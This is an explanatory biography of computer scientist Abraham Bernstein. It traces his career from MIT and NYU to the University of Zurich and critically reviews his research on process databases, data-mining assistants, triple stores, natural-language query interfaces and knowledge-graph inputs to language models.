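# Abraham Bernstein: career and research from MIT Sloan to the University of Zurich

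## Education, academic posts and honours

Abraham (Avi) Bernstein is a computer scientist and full professor of informatics at the University of Zurich. He heads the Dynamic and Distributed Information Systems group (DDIS), which studies how to store, link and analyse data, and directs the university's Digital Society Initiative (DSI), a cross-faculty body for research on digitalization and society. His University of Zurich staff page, *Abraham Bernstein*, lists all three posts. His 2026 papers include one on a platform for experiments with recommender systems, one on how programmers revise their code notebooks, and one on voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that compare a voter's political answers with those of candidates or parties to find a match.

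Most of the recorded information about Bernstein's career comes from him or from institutions that employed or elected him. These sources are reliable enough for job titles, which a university has little reason to get wrong, but less reliable for judging how much an award means.

### From ETH to MIT and New York

Bernstein earned a diploma in computer science at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology. The diploma was the single long degree that Swiss universities awarded before they split their courses into a bachelor's and a master's. In *Abraham Bernstein*, the Berlin science foundation Falling Walls treats it as comparable to a Master of Science. He also worked in industry before he came to the University of Zurich, but it is unclear where, or whether this was before or after his doctorate. He mentions the work only briefly, without naming an employer or giving dates, in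 the biographies he offers for others to use, which the university hosts as *Vita/Bio*.

Bernstein received his doctorate in 2000 from the Sloan School of Management, MIT's business school. Unusually for a computer scientist, his degree is in management, with a concentration in information technologies. His adviser was Thomas W. Malone, with whom he worked at the school's Center for Coordination Science, which studied how people and programs manage activities that depend on one another. His dissertation, *Populating the specificity frontier* (Bernstein, 2000), was partly software engineering. In it he set out to build a tool that would support work at any point between a fixed procedure and an improvised one. ProQuest, which catalogues American dissertations, classed it under management, computer science and information science, in that order, and listed it in the humanities and social sciences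 series of its abstracts.

He went from MIT to New York University's Stern School of Business, where he was an assistant professor of information systems from 2000 to 2002. Information systems is the study of how organizations use computing. A computer scientist may want to know how quickly a database answers a query, while a researcher in information systems is likely to ask whether the sales staff use it, what they do instead, and whether buying it helped the firm. American universities usually place the subject in the business school, so someone who builds software can earn a doctorate at one business school and hold a first professorship at another.

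### The chair in Zurich

Bernstein moved to the University of Zurich after New York, in or about 2002. The university's profiles list nothing between his New York post and his present title, so his starting rank and the date of his full professorship are unclear. He was a full professor by 27 August 2019, the date of a CV from the University of Zurich (2019). He was probably promoted to that rank at some point in those seventeen years, since an assistant professor with two years' experience would not normally be appointed directly to a full professorship, but this is a guess.

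Bernstein chaired the Department of Informatics from the beginning of 2016 until the middle of 2018, according to *Abraham Bernstein*, his profile on the University of Zurich's DSI site. One English version of his CV lists him as "Chair" of the "Department of Informatics" and another as "Director" of the "Institute of Computer Science", but both are translations from the German and refer to the same office at the Institut für Informatik. He also sat on the board of his faculty, though the university does not specify the years.

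Informatics is the usual European name for computer science. At Zurich, unusually, the department belongs to the Faculty of Business, Economics and Informatics, according to the University of Zurich's *Abraham Bernstein*, his profile on the university's cybersecurity site. This largely explains how a doctor of management came to hold a chair in informatics. His degree might have looked like a detour at a university that groups computer scientists with engineers. In Zurich his colleagues included economists and management scholars as well as computer scientists, and they would all have understood the background of a candidate with an ETH diploma in computer science, a dissertation built around a working prototype and two years of teaching information systems.

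Bernstein describes his own work in much the same way. In nearly every version of his biography, he says it draws on social science (organizational psychology, sociology and, in some versions, economics) as well as computer science and artificial intelligence. The university's profiles do not give the reasons for his appointment, so this explanation is still an inference from his degrees and the make-up of the faculty.

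### Ontologies and the Semantic Web

Bernstein lists the Semantic Web first among the research interests on his staff page. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, began promoting this project in the late 1990s. Ordinary web pages are meant for human readers. A browser can detect that a line of text is bold or links to another page, but not that it is a phone number, or whose. The Semantic Web project set out to publish data in a form whose meaning programs can process.

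Every person, place or object gets an identifier that works across the web, and every fact is written as a triple of subject, property and object, such as "Bernstein, works at, University of Zurich". Anyone can publish more triples about the same identifier, so facts from separate sites can link up without anyone planning it.

Triples alone are of limited use to a program because they don't specify what "works at" implies. An ontology does. Computer scientists borrowed the word from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists, and use it for an explicit, machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. An ontology of employment might define "works at" as a relation that always links a person to an organization. From the triple above, a program could then infer that Bernstein is a person and the University of Zurich is an organization, though nobody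 had entered either fact.

Bernstein's staff page links, near the phone number, to a one-kilobyte file in FOAF ("Friend of a Friend"), an ontology for describing people and their connections. FOAF has a class for persons and a property, "knows", that relates one person to another. If one file contained the triple that Bernstein knows Malone, and a file on another server gave Malone's place of work, a program would need to read both to find where the people Bernstein knows are employed.

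It could do so only if the two files used the same identifier for Malone. But independent publishers tend to choose different identifiers and ontologies for the same things, so somebody has to work out which terms match. Computer scientists call this problem heterogeneous data integration, and it is also among Bernstein's listed interests.

This subject is connected to his time at the business schools, even though it looks remote from management. A program can help with an organization's work, or use data on the web, only if somebody has described that work or data in terms the program can process.

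### Honours

Of Bernstein's honours, his membership of the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) has the clearest grounds. He was one of fifteen new individual members for 2020 (SATW, 2020). Existing members elected them by secret ballot, bringing the number of ordinary individual members to 319. The academy's short citation, in SATW's *Abraham Bernstein*, recognises his scientific achievements in the web sciences and his contributions to the importance of informatics across disciplines as society digitalizes. The emphasis on other disciplines is the more distinctive part, since the citation for David Basin of ETH Zurich, who joined in the same year, covers only technical work (information security, cryptography and software with guaranteed security).

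In June 2014, Bernstein and his former doctoral student Katharina Reinecke, by then a professor at the University of Michigan, won the European Research Paper of the Year award from CIONET, a European association of chief information officers. Their paper, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2013, presents a method for making user interfaces adapt automatically to the user's culture. In *Abraham Bernstein and Katharina Reinecke Win the European Research Paper...*, Bernstein (2014) writes that the winner was chosen from 28 papers by European authors in *MIS Quarterly* and *Information Systems Research*, which he calls the two top journals in information systems. The eight jurors included people from Amazon Europe, McCain Foods and the organizing committee of the London Olympics.

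After the journal's referees had judged the paper's scholarship, a jury of eight IT executives chose it from 28 papers as the one most worth their attention. In a notice from the University of Zurich, Bernstein and his department emphasize that the jury consisted entirely of IT executives, and infer that the paper has had a profound practical impact. That is a stretch, because the jury's opinion is valuable but doesn't show that companies have used the method.

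His own group reported two smaller prizes, both listed in the University of Zurich's *Awards* (2023). One is an honorable mention in 2022 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, for an experiment comparing how people take ethical advice from an AI system and from a human expert. Suzanne Tolmeijer was the first author and Bernstein the last of five. The other is a prize for the best special-session paper at the 2023 International Conference on Multimedia Modeling. That paper grew out of Viktor Lakic's bachelor's thesis on "link rot", the decay of research datasets whose entries are web addresses that stop working. A team that repeats an experiment on a dataset with missing entries may get a different result even if it makes no mistakes. Lakic collected the data, and Luca Rossetto and Bernstein were his co-authors.

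The Swiss business magazine *Bilanz* also named Bernstein a "Digital Shaper" in 2017, an honour that reflects his public profile rather than scientific achievement.

### Editorial and professional offices

Bernstein has been an editor of the *Journal of Web Semantics* and an associate editor of two journals of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists. One covers internet technology, and the other covers interactive intelligent systems, which are programs that combine some form of AI with a human user. An associate editor typically finds referees for a submission and recommends whether to publish it, so these posts are a sign of standing among specialists. Bernstein says only that he "has served" in these posts and gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he still holds any of them.

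The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, made Bernstein an external member of the committee that evaluates applications to Ambizione, its programme for early-career researchers. His department at the University of Zurich announced this in an undated notice, *Avi Bernstein elected SNSF evaluation committee member*.

Some other offices are difficult to date. The DSI's site lists him as director of the Citizen Science Center that the University of Zurich runs with ETH, and as president of the steering committee for a national research programme on digital transformation. But the text is almost identical to the August 2019 CV, so it may describe the offices he held then.

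Tolmeijer (2020), in *Prof. Bernstein on University of Lucern's Council*, announced on the DDIS blog that Bernstein would serve on the University of Lucerne's council for four years "in an advisory capacity". The word "advisory" appears to be a mistake. The council is the university's strategic and supervisory body, and the cantonal government elects four to eight of its members from academia, business, culture and society. In the university's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, Bernstein is on the council list as of 1 May 2024, and only the rector has an advisory voice.

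It is also unclear whether Bernstein served continuously. He is missing from the list as of 1 June 2025 in the University of Lucerne's *Jahresbericht 2024*, but appears again in the list as of 1 May 2026 in the *Jahresbericht 2025*. A four-year term that began in late 2020 would have ended in late 2024, so he most likely left then and the canton elected him again within the next eighteen months or so. The university does not explain the gap, which could also be a clerical omission in the June 2025 list.

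## Research at MIT and NYU on describing and choosing processes

Bernstein studied processes at the business schools of MIT and NYU. A process is a set of activities, done by people or programs, that together produce a result. Examples are hiring an employee and using past records to decide which donors to write to. At MIT he helped build a database of processes, then worked on software for processes that nobody can fully describe in advance. At NYU he turned to data analysis and built a program that lists and ranks the possible ways to do an analysis.

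### The Process Handbook

*Tools for inventing organizations* (Malone, Crowston and colleagues, 1999) described the first five years of the Process Handbook, an online collection of descriptions of how organizations do things. Bernstein was one of the paper's twelve authors and had co-written an earlier article on the project's software. Consulting firms already kept databases of "best practice", so the team assumed that such a library was possible and useful, and wanted a better way to arrange one.

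Like most methods of mapping processes, the Handbook breaks a process into parts, but it also sorts processes by type. "Sell something" has parts such as identifying potential customers, informing them, delivering the product and receiving payment, and types such as "Sell by mail order" and "Sell in retail store". Each type inherits the parts of the general process unless somebody changes them. Someone entering "Sell by mail order" only has to replace "identify potential customers" with "obtain mailing lists". If an editor later improves the general description of payment, the software makes the same change in every type of selling that still uses it.

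Inheritance comes from object-oriented programming, where it usually applies to things. A savings account, for example, is a kind of account. Malone and his co-authors applied it to processes. They also grouped the types of a process by question, such as how to sell or what to sell. Selling in a shop can sensibly be compared with selling by mail order, but not with selling car parts.

The other half of the theory is about coordination, which they defined as managing the dependencies between activities. They distinguished three kinds:

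- A flow dependency arises when one activity produces something that another uses. The right thing has to reach the right place at the right time.
- A sharing dependency arises when several activities need the same resource, such as a machine, a budget or a person's time.
- A fit dependency arises when several activities together produce one thing. The engineers who design a car's engine, transmission and body have to make sure the pieces go together.

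Each kind of dependency comes with a list of ways to manage it. If three workers need one machine, they can take turns in order of arrival, work in time slots fixed beforehand, let a manager decide, or bid for it. Someone redesigning a process can identify the dependency and go through its list. The team's working hypothesis was that every other dependency is a special case or a combination of these three kinds.

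The size of the Handbook is unclear. Malone and colleagues wrote that it contained over 3,400 activities, but the entries in their table, dated October 1996, add up to 1,955. They revised the paper two years after that date, so they may have updated the figure in the text but not the table.

They tested the Handbook at a company they call Firm A, a client of the consultancy AT Kearney, which sponsored the research. Firm A was growing fast in a tight labour market. Hiring had become slow and expensive, and its business units hoarded candidates or bid against each other for the same person. About eight people from MIT, the consultancy and the firm searched the Handbook for ideas.

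They began with the entry for hiring, which included paying the employee, a step missing from the firm's own flowcharts. A correct first paycheck confirms that the new employee's details have reached the right administrative systems. Next they moved to the more general process of buying, since an employer buys somebody's time, and looked at other types of buying. Motorola's quality audits of its suppliers gave them the idea of quality ratings for recruiters.

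Their most elaborate idea came from a sharing dependency. All the open positions drew on the time of a limited number of recruiters, and managers in each unit decided who handled which search. The team considered having recruiters bid for each vacancy instead by estimating how long they needed to fill it. The firm would adjust the fee if they did much better or worse than their estimate. Bids could reflect knowledge that the existing system often left unused. For example, a recruiter who had just placed a C++ programmer and knew of three other good candidates could bid low on the next such vacancy.

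The project ended before Firm A put any of these ideas into practice, and nobody evaluated them quantitatively. Malone and his co-authors say that their field studies were not controlled experiments. Eight people, some from a management consultancy, might well have thought of bidding without a database, and there was no second team working without one for comparison. The study illustrates well how to use the Handbook, but it is weak evidence that using it leads to better ideas than a day of brainstorming without it.

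### The specificity frontier

The Handbook acknowledged that any fixed description can make a process look more stable and routine than it is, so it stored a typical version alongside many variations. Bernstein's dissertation addressed a related problem in the software that people use while they work.

In his abstract, Bernstein divides most existing systems into two groups. Workflow managers and similar tools automate a fixed process, and are often inflexible and hard to change. Email and groupware can serve almost any process but give no specific help. An insurer, for example, might have a workflow system that sends each claim from desk to desk in a set order. After a flood brings in thousands of unusual claims, the staff may need to skip or rearrange steps. They can switch to email, but then no software tracks which approvals are missing.

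Bernstein calls the range between these extremes the specificity frontier. He wanted users of a single system to be able to move back and forth along it as their needs changed. The insurer's staff, for example, could improvise for the first few days, then turn the steps that had worked into a fixed procedure, and loosen it later.

His prototype integrated previously unconnected technologies. He meant to use it to assess how well the approach supported processes that change or that take shape only as people carry them out. The abstract gives no results from that assessment, so it does not show that the prototype helped a working group.

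Bernstein also proposed to reconcile some of the differences between two theoretical views of work. Some researchers understand work as carrying out a plan. Others see it as "situated action", in which people decide what to do based on their circumstances. If processes vary in how specific they are, each view may describe one end of the range well. This is probably enough for a software designer, who has to support both kinds of work anyway, but it is less likely to satisfy a sociologist who thinks that people improvise even when they follow a strict procedure.

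On his Zurich project page, Bernstein names three MIT professors as collaborators on this work: Malone; Wanda Orlikowski, who studies how organizations use technology; and Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist known for work on AI in medicine. Bernstein alone wrote the conference paper on the idea, *How can cooperative work tools support dynamic group process?* (Bernstein, 2000). The paper later became the last chapter of *Organizing Business Knowledge* (Malone, Crowston and Herman, 2003), a book on the Process Handbook.

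### The Intelligent Discovery Assistant

At NYU, Bernstein worked with Foster Provost and Shawndra Hill of the Stern School on data mining, the search for useful patterns in data. A data miner typically prepares the data, applies a learning algorithm and then adjusts the resulting model. Each stage has many options, and only some combinations work. Even experts try few of them. In the 2000 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, decision trees were the only type of algorithm that more than a fifth of the 30 teams tried.

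In *Towards Intelligent Assistance for a Data Mining Process*, Bernstein, Provost and Hill proposed the Intelligent Discovery Assistant (IDA), a program that lists the valid ways to analyse a data set and ranks them by what the user wants. They built a prototype.

A bank might want to predict which borrowers will default, using a file that records each borrower's income as a number. The program first checks which columns hold numbers and which hold categories. The user then states the goal and how much speed matters compared with accuracy.

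Next, the program searches its ontology of data-mining techniques. Each technique's entry lists the conditions the data must meet, what the technique does to the data, and estimates of its effect on speed, accuracy and how easy the model is to understand. One technique, the naive Bayes classifier, learns how often each value occurs among defaulters and among other borrowers, then combines these frequencies as though the attributes were independent.

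Many versions of naive Bayes accept only categories, so the bank's file fails the precondition. The ontology also has an entry for discretization, which sorts numbers into bands, such as ten income brackets. Because this step leaves no numbers in the file, the program builds a plan that discretizes first and then runs naive Bayes, and it never adds a second discretization step.

The search continues after it finds a valid plan, because users often can't say exactly what they want until they see the options. The program then scores each plan by combining the estimates for its steps. Once the user picks a plan, the program can generate the code and run it.

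The ontology resembles the Process Handbook. Someone who adds a new decision-tree algorithm files it under "Decision Tree". The algorithm inherits some properties from that category, and the person enters only the rest.

The prototype generated 163,840 candidate processes when the only rule was the order of the three stages. Checking preconditions and effects reduced these to 597 valid ones, less than half of one percent. When the user asked for a model that was easy to understand, the top-ranked process sampled the data, selected the most useful attributes, learned a set of rules and pruned those rules. Bernstein and his colleagues knew of nobody who had used that combination.

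#### Speed and accuracy

To test the rankings, they restricted the program to seven techniques, which gave 16 valid plans. They ran all 16 on 22 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection used to compare algorithms, and compared the actual order with the predicted one. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

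For speed, the average was about 0.85. The predictions were worst on the smallest data set, which had 294 records, but speed hardly matters there. Many of the plans start by discarding 90% of the data, so it is easy to guess that they are faster. Bernstein and Provost's earlier working paper, *An Intelligent Assistant for the Knowledge Discovery Process*, had therefore compared their ranking with one that simply put these sampling plans first. Their ranking did better on all 15 data sets.

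The researchers also timed all 16 plans on one extra data set and used that order for all the others. This much cruder method did just as well, with an average of 0.86. But combining estimates lets someone add a technique without timing everything again.

Accuracy was harder to predict. In the working paper, Bernstein and Provost had scored each technique by hand, using their own experience and the literature. The resulting rankings were fairly good on about half of the data sets and worse than random on some. To improve the rankings, they had the program test every plan on one half of a data set, then compared the resulting order with the order on the other half. The average correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.86 on data sets with 5,000 records or more.

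This works, but it gives up the original idea of predicting accuracy from what experts know about the techniques. Running every plan is also slow on large data sets. Trials on a tenth of the data were quicker, but on three of the six largest data sets they gave rankings little better than chance. The rankings mostly stabilized once the program used about half the data.

#### The 1998 KDD Cup

The researchers also tried the program on a real problem from the 1998 KDD Cup. A veterans' association wanted to know which past donors to write to, and each letter cost 68 cents. About 5% of people gave, and the average gift was $15.60, so a letter to a random person brought in about 78 cents. Writing to everyone in the test data would have made a profit of $10,560. Nine of the 21 contestants did worse, and the winner made $14,712.

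The program did badly with its standard three-stage template. The plan it ranked first, a neural network, made $6,919 and would have placed 17th. Its second choice would have placed ninth and was the only one of the six plans to make more money than writing to everyone.

Bernstein and his co-authors then added a template that specialists in direct marketing use. One model estimates the probability that a person will give, and another estimates how much they will give if they do. Multiplying the two gives the expected donation, and the association writes to anyone whose expected donation is more than 68 cents. The template does not specify which algorithm to use for each model, so the program could fill it in eight ways. It ranked these and the original six using only the training data. The top-ranked combination, logistic regression for the probability and a neural network for the amount,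 made $14,914 on the test data, $202 more than the winner.

The test supports the idea that the program can help people share knowledge. Once a specialist has entered a method, the program can combine it with other people's algorithms, and a user who has never heard of the method can get a near-expert result. The test doesn't show that the program would have won, because the researchers knew what the winners had done when they added the template, and they took their choice of variables from a 2001 paper by others.

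Bernstein and his co-authors thought this would make an IDA more valuable to a team as more people contributed to it. They admitted they had no real experimental support for this, but pointed to studies of similar tools, including one of software helpline staff who shared a database.

The prototype also could not build plans that loop back to an earlier step. It did not help with constructing new variables from raw data, which the authors assumed was crucial in the contest. Trying many plans on the same data also increases the chance that the best one was just lucky. The biggest gap was that no data miners had used the program in a study, so nobody knew whether it would help them.

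### Data scientists and GPT-4

More than twenty years after Bernstein began this work, his Zurich group did give users an assistant. In *AI support for data scientists*, Ramasamy, Sarasua and Bernstein (2025) studied how data scientists work with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The model suggested the next piece of code inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code, results and text. Unlike in the earlier work, nobody wrote an ontology of techniques.

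They recruited 28 data scientists through the freelance platform Upwork and randomly assigned them to four groups of seven. Participants in the first group could tell the model which step they were on, such as loading data or modelling. In the second, each suggestion came with three alternatives. The third group had both features, and the fourth had neither. Everyone did a descriptive task, finding the US states and mental health indicators that were most strongly correlated in survey data, and a predictive task, detecting credit card fraud.

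Naming the step raised the probability that participants accepted a suggestion by 16.57% (apparently percentage points). It also seems to have saved effort, since the two groups with this feature made 148 and 144 requests, compared with 211 and 202 in the others. But it had no significant effect on how well people did the tasks, so they may just have found the suggestions more agreeable. Participants did better, and accepted more suggestions, on the predictive task. Ramasamy and colleagues suspect this is because code for prediction tends to follow standard patterns that are easy for a model to reproduce.

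Showing alternatives had no significant effect on acceptance or on scores. This result is the most relevant to the IDA, which is based on the idea that people benefit from seeing options they would have overlooked. In the groups that saw alternatives, 91% of the accepted suggestions were the model's main suggestion. Some participants did say that the alternatives showed them new libraries and ways of writing code.

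This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the study was small. According to the paper's calculation, it had a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect. GPT-4's three alternatives are also a poor substitute for a ranked list of valid plans. Two participants complained that the assistant suggested libraries that were not installed. An IDA could rule out those suggestions if someone had entered the requirement as a precondition, but GPT-4 had no list of preconditions to check.

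The tasks were simple, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer AI agents can carry out a whole analysis and choose the steps themselves, so people are left to check those choices afterwards. *MUSE* (2026) is a system that helps people understand and steer such agents. In its user study, 15 participants worked with agents running on the newer models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents still made mistakes like those of human data scientists.

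## Research in Zurich on storing and using linked data

At MIT and NYU, Bernstein built programs that relied on people to describe processes and techniques in a form software could use. In Zurich, much of his group's work has been on how programs can store facts that people have published in such a form, find the right ones and pass them on in a way that people or other programs can use.

In spring 2025, dblp, a bibliography of computer science, listed 47 journal articles and 151 conference papers from Bernstein's whole career, and he has published more since. His recent papers, nearly all co-authored, cover topics including data streams, privacy, video search, trust in voice assistants, and auctions to finance free data on the web. DDIS also works on news recommendation and voting advice as part of Bernstein's research on democracy. Many of his papers deal with linked data, from a 2008 database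 design to recent experiments with language models.

### Hexastore

Triples such as "Ben, works at, MIT" form a knowledge graph, a network in which subjects and objects are points and properties are labelled links. A single library catalogue can produce tens of millions of triples, so a database needs a way to find the few that answer a question without reading the rest.

Many early systems kept all the triples in one long table. In 2007 Daniel Abadi and colleagues proposed giving each property its own table, sorted by subject, a design known as vertical partitioning. To find out where Ben works, a program opens only the "works at" table. But a question about how Ben is connected to MIT includes no property, so the program has to open every table.

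Weiss, Karras and Bernstein (2008), in *Hexastore*, proposed sorting the triples in every possible order. Cathrin Weiss worked with Bernstein in Zurich, and Panagiotis Karras was at the National University of Singapore. Three elements have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so a Hexastore has six indexes. Take these five triples:

- Anna, studied at, MIT
- Anna, works at, Yale
- Ben, works at, MIT
- Ben, advises, Carla
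- Carla, studied at, Yale

Each index suits a different question. The abbreviations give the order in which it sorts subject (s), property (p) and object (o).

| Index | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| spo | What do we know about Anna? | studied at: MIT; works at: Yale |
| sop | How is Ben connected to MIT? | works at |
| pso | Where does each person work? | Anna: Yale; Ben: MIT |
| pos | Who works at MIT? | Ben |
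| osp | Who has any connection with MIT? | Anna: studied at; Ben: works at |
| ops | What kinds of connection do people have with Yale? | studied at: Carla; works at: Anna |

The sorting also helps with questions that combine several facts, such as who has a connection with both MIT and Yale. The osp index lists Anna and Ben under MIT, and Anna and Carla under Yale. Because both lists are in the same order, a program can find Anna by reading through them together once, a method called a merge join. With unsorted lists, the program would have to sort them first or use a slower method.

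#### Why the space grows fivefold

Each of the six indexes has three levels. The spo index, for example, has an entry for Anna, a list of properties under Anna, and a list of objects under each property. If the indexes were stored separately, a triple could need three entries in each, or 18 in all, compared with three in a plain table.

But the spo and pso indexes end in the same lists. A program reaches MIT whether it looks up Anna or "studied at" first, so the two indexes can share one copy of that last list. Likewise, sop and osp can share their lists of properties, and pos and ops can share their lists of subjects. Sharing reduces the 18 entries to 15, which is five times the original three.

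This is the worst case, where every subject, property and object occurs only once. Real data usually takes less space because entries repeat. Ben, for example, appears in two of the triples above but needs only one top-level entry in spo. The limit applies only to the short numeric codes that the indexes use for names. A separate table stores the names.

The method is practical because a triple has only three parts. An ordinary database table with six columns would have 720 possible orders.

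#### The tests

Weiss and colleagues ran their tests on the catalogue of the MIT libraries and a synthetic benchmark describing ten universities. After cleaning, the catalogue had 61,233,949 triples with 285 different properties. The benchmark had 6,865,225 triples with 18 properties. They tested progressively larger portions of each, but their charts stop at about six million triples, roughly a tenth of the library data. The prototype kept everything in main memory, so the machine's 16 gigabytes may have set the limit.

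They compared Hexastore with two versions of vertical partitioning that they built themselves. The first had only the pso index. The second added pos, which Abadi's team had suggested but not implemented. Hexastore was typically 10 to 1,000 times faster than the first and 10 to 100 times faster than the second.

The gains depended heavily on the question. On three of the seven library questions, which came from Abadi's team, the two-index version worked the same way as Hexastore, so the other four indexes made no difference. The largest gain came on the university data, where Hexastore found everyone connected with the courses a particular professor taught 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the one-index version.

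Weiss and colleagues wrote the university questions themselves, and several left the property open, a kind of question which vertical partitioning handles poorly. They argued that such questions are common, for instance in social networks, but gave no figures on how often people ask them. They also didn't run the specialised database software that had given Abadi's team its best results. The experiment is good evidence that the extra indexes help with open-ended questions, but it doesn't establish how much faster a working library system would become.

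In practice, Hexastore used about four times as much memory as the one-index version. Adding or changing a triple was also slow because it affected all six indexes. Weiss and colleagues argued that storage was getting cheaper, that engineers could predict the maximum needed, and that existing applications didn't involve massive updates. The design therefore suits only data that changes slowly. They also noticed that their tests seldom used the ops index, and suggested choosing indexes to suit the queries people run.

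Storing triples in several orders is now common, though the number varies. At the same 2008 conference, Thomas Neumann and Gerhard Weikum presented RDF-3X, which also stored all six orders but compressed them and kept them on disk. QLever, a newer engine from the University of Freiburg, builds six by default. Apache Jena, a widely used open-source toolkit, uses three for plain triples (spo, pos and osp). These three are enough to look up any combination of known elements, but they don't provide every sorted list that a merge join might need. Weiss and colleagues had criticized Kowari, an earlier system with three such orders, for the same reason.

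### Questions in ordinary language

A fast database is of little use to people who can't write its query language. The standard language for triples is SPARQL, in which "Who works at MIT?" becomes something like `SELECT ?who WHERE { ?who :worksAt :MIT }`. The user has to know the syntax and also that the property is named "worksAt" rather than, say, "employer".

Esther Kaufmann worked on this problem with Bernstein. Programs that interpret English well needed a lot of background knowledge about their subject, as the University of Zurich explains on the project's page, and this made them hard to move to a new one. The group therefore built five fairly simple interfaces. Kaufmann and Bernstein (2007), in *How Useful are Natural Language Interfaces to the Semantic Web*, compared four of them with 48 users:

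- NLP-Reduce accepted keywords, fragments or full sentences.
- Querix accepted only full English questions with certain openings, such as "which" or "how many". If a question was ambiguous, it asked the user to choose a meaning.
- Ginseng offered a menu of possible next words as the user typed, so that people could write only questions it could process.
- Semantic Crystal displayed the data's structure as a diagram, and users built a formal query by clicking on it.

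The users clearly preferred full sentences, as in Querix, to keywords or the clickable diagram. Kaufmann and Bernstein concluded that natural-language interfaces are useful to people who query such data only occasionally. They returned to the subject in a 2010 journal article, *Evaluating the usability of natural language query languages and interfaces*.

The preference is somewhat surprising, since keywords take less typing and people already used them in web search. Users may have preferred full questions because these made it clearer what they had asked. But the four programs differed in more than their query language. Querix's clarifying questions may have reassured people, and if so, a keyword interface with the same feature might have been just as popular.

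Elbedweihy, Wrigley and colleagues (2012), including Bernstein, called Kaufmann's comparison one of the first evaluations of its kind. Later research with other interfaces gave a different result. Casual users preferred filling in a form, while experts found a graph most intuitive and a controlled language like Ginseng's restrictive. So the 2007 result probably doesn't hold for every group of users or every design.

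The group has since used language models for the translation. In 2023 Ruijie Wang, Zhiruo Zhang, Luca Rossetto, Florian Ruosch and Bernstein presented NLQxform, which turns a question into SPARQL. They later added a user interface for asking questions about dblp.

### ConceptFormer

A language model can also answer questions directly, but it may have learned a fact badly or never have seen it. Retrieval-augmented generation, a common remedy, looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. If the facts come from a knowledge graph, a program usually writes them out as text. For a question about Albert Einstein, it might add "facial hair walrus moustache" and dozens of other irrelevant facts.

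This text takes up space, measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that language models read. In the experiments in *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025), the facts about one entity took 130 tokens on average and up to 800 for famous entities. Joel Barmettler had begun the project as a master's thesis in Zurich, *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, 2024). He, Bernstein and Rossetto, who had since moved to Dublin City University, presented a version at a workshop of the ACM Web Conference in 2026.

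A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. ConceptFormer compresses the facts about an entity into one to 20 such vectors and inserts these, rather than text, after the entity's name. The model then processes them as if they were additional words.

To make a vector, ConceptFormer first finds the entity in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, and takes up to 100 of its direct neighbours. Let C be a vector for the entity, Nᵢ a vector for neighbour i, and Eᵢ a vector for the property that links them. ConceptFormer gives each neighbour a score:

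sᵢ = (C W_Q) · (Nᵢ W_K + Eᵢ) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors, typically 768, and W_Q and W_K are tables of numbers that ConceptFormer learns in training. The softmax function turns the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to 1. ConceptFormer then computes the weighted sum of the neighbours, Σ aᵢ Nᵢ W_V, where W_V is another learned table. Further layers convert this sum into a vector that the language model can take as input. Each output vector has its own tables, so different vectors can emphasise different neighbours.

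The formula doesn't include the user's question, so a program can calculate the vectors for every entity in advance and look them up later. But a few vectors then have to hold the information needed to answer any question about Einstein, whether it concerns his appearance or his place of birth.

To train ConceptFormer, Barmettler and his co-authors gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, sentences that stopped just before a fact, such as "Albert Einstein wore a". They adjusted ConceptFormer to make the right continuation more likely and left GPT-2 unchanged. They started with 21.5 million sentences that another model had written from Wikidata triples, then used 6.4 million snippets from Wikipedia. The test sentences were about different entities from the training sentences.

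They counted an answer as correct if each of its tokens was among the model's ten most likely predictions at that point. The smallest GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters, did much better with the vectors:

| Model and added facts | Wikipedia sentences | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B, none | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 0.1B, facts as text | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| GPT-2 0.1B, one vector | 61.1% | 28.8% |
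| GPT-2 0.1B, 15 vectors | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, none | 73.0% | 24.5% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, facts as text | 90.6% | 72.2% |

On Wikipedia sentences, GPT-2 with 15 vectors performed almost as well as LLaMA-2, a model more than 50 times its size. Even one vector worked much better than text that took up about 130 times as much of the prompt. On synthetic sentences, however, text was slightly better than 15 vectors by this measure. LLaMA-2 with text performed best on both types of sentences.

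The comparison with text is also a little unfair. ConceptFormer was trained on millions of sentences in the same format as the test, while GPT-2 received the written facts without that training. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of word usually completes these sentences. A version of GPT-2 trained to use written facts would have been a better comparison.

ConceptFormer also helped GPT-2 answer actual questions, but the results were modest. On 2,463 questions from a standard collection, the share with a correct answer among GPT-2's top five predictions rose from zero to 28.3%. Barmettler and colleagues note that specialised systems can answer more than 75%.

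They expected the method to extend to larger models with little adaptation, but tested the vectors only with the smallest GPT-2 model. They also used only an entity's direct neighbours, so the vectors for Einstein would include his birthplace but not necessarily the country it is in. The method also requires inserting vectors into the model, which isn't possible with a commercial service that accepts only text. Current models accept much longer prompts than GPT-2, so the saving in space now matters mainly for prompts that mention many entities.

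### HypER

*HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses links between scientific papers to help a language model propose medical hypotheses. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, so a citation doesn't reliably show how ideas developed. The team therefore looked for chains in which each paper drew on the findings of the one before. Rosni Vasu, Cristina Sarasua and Bernstein worked on it in Zurich, with Chandrayee Basu of Cornell University and Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI.

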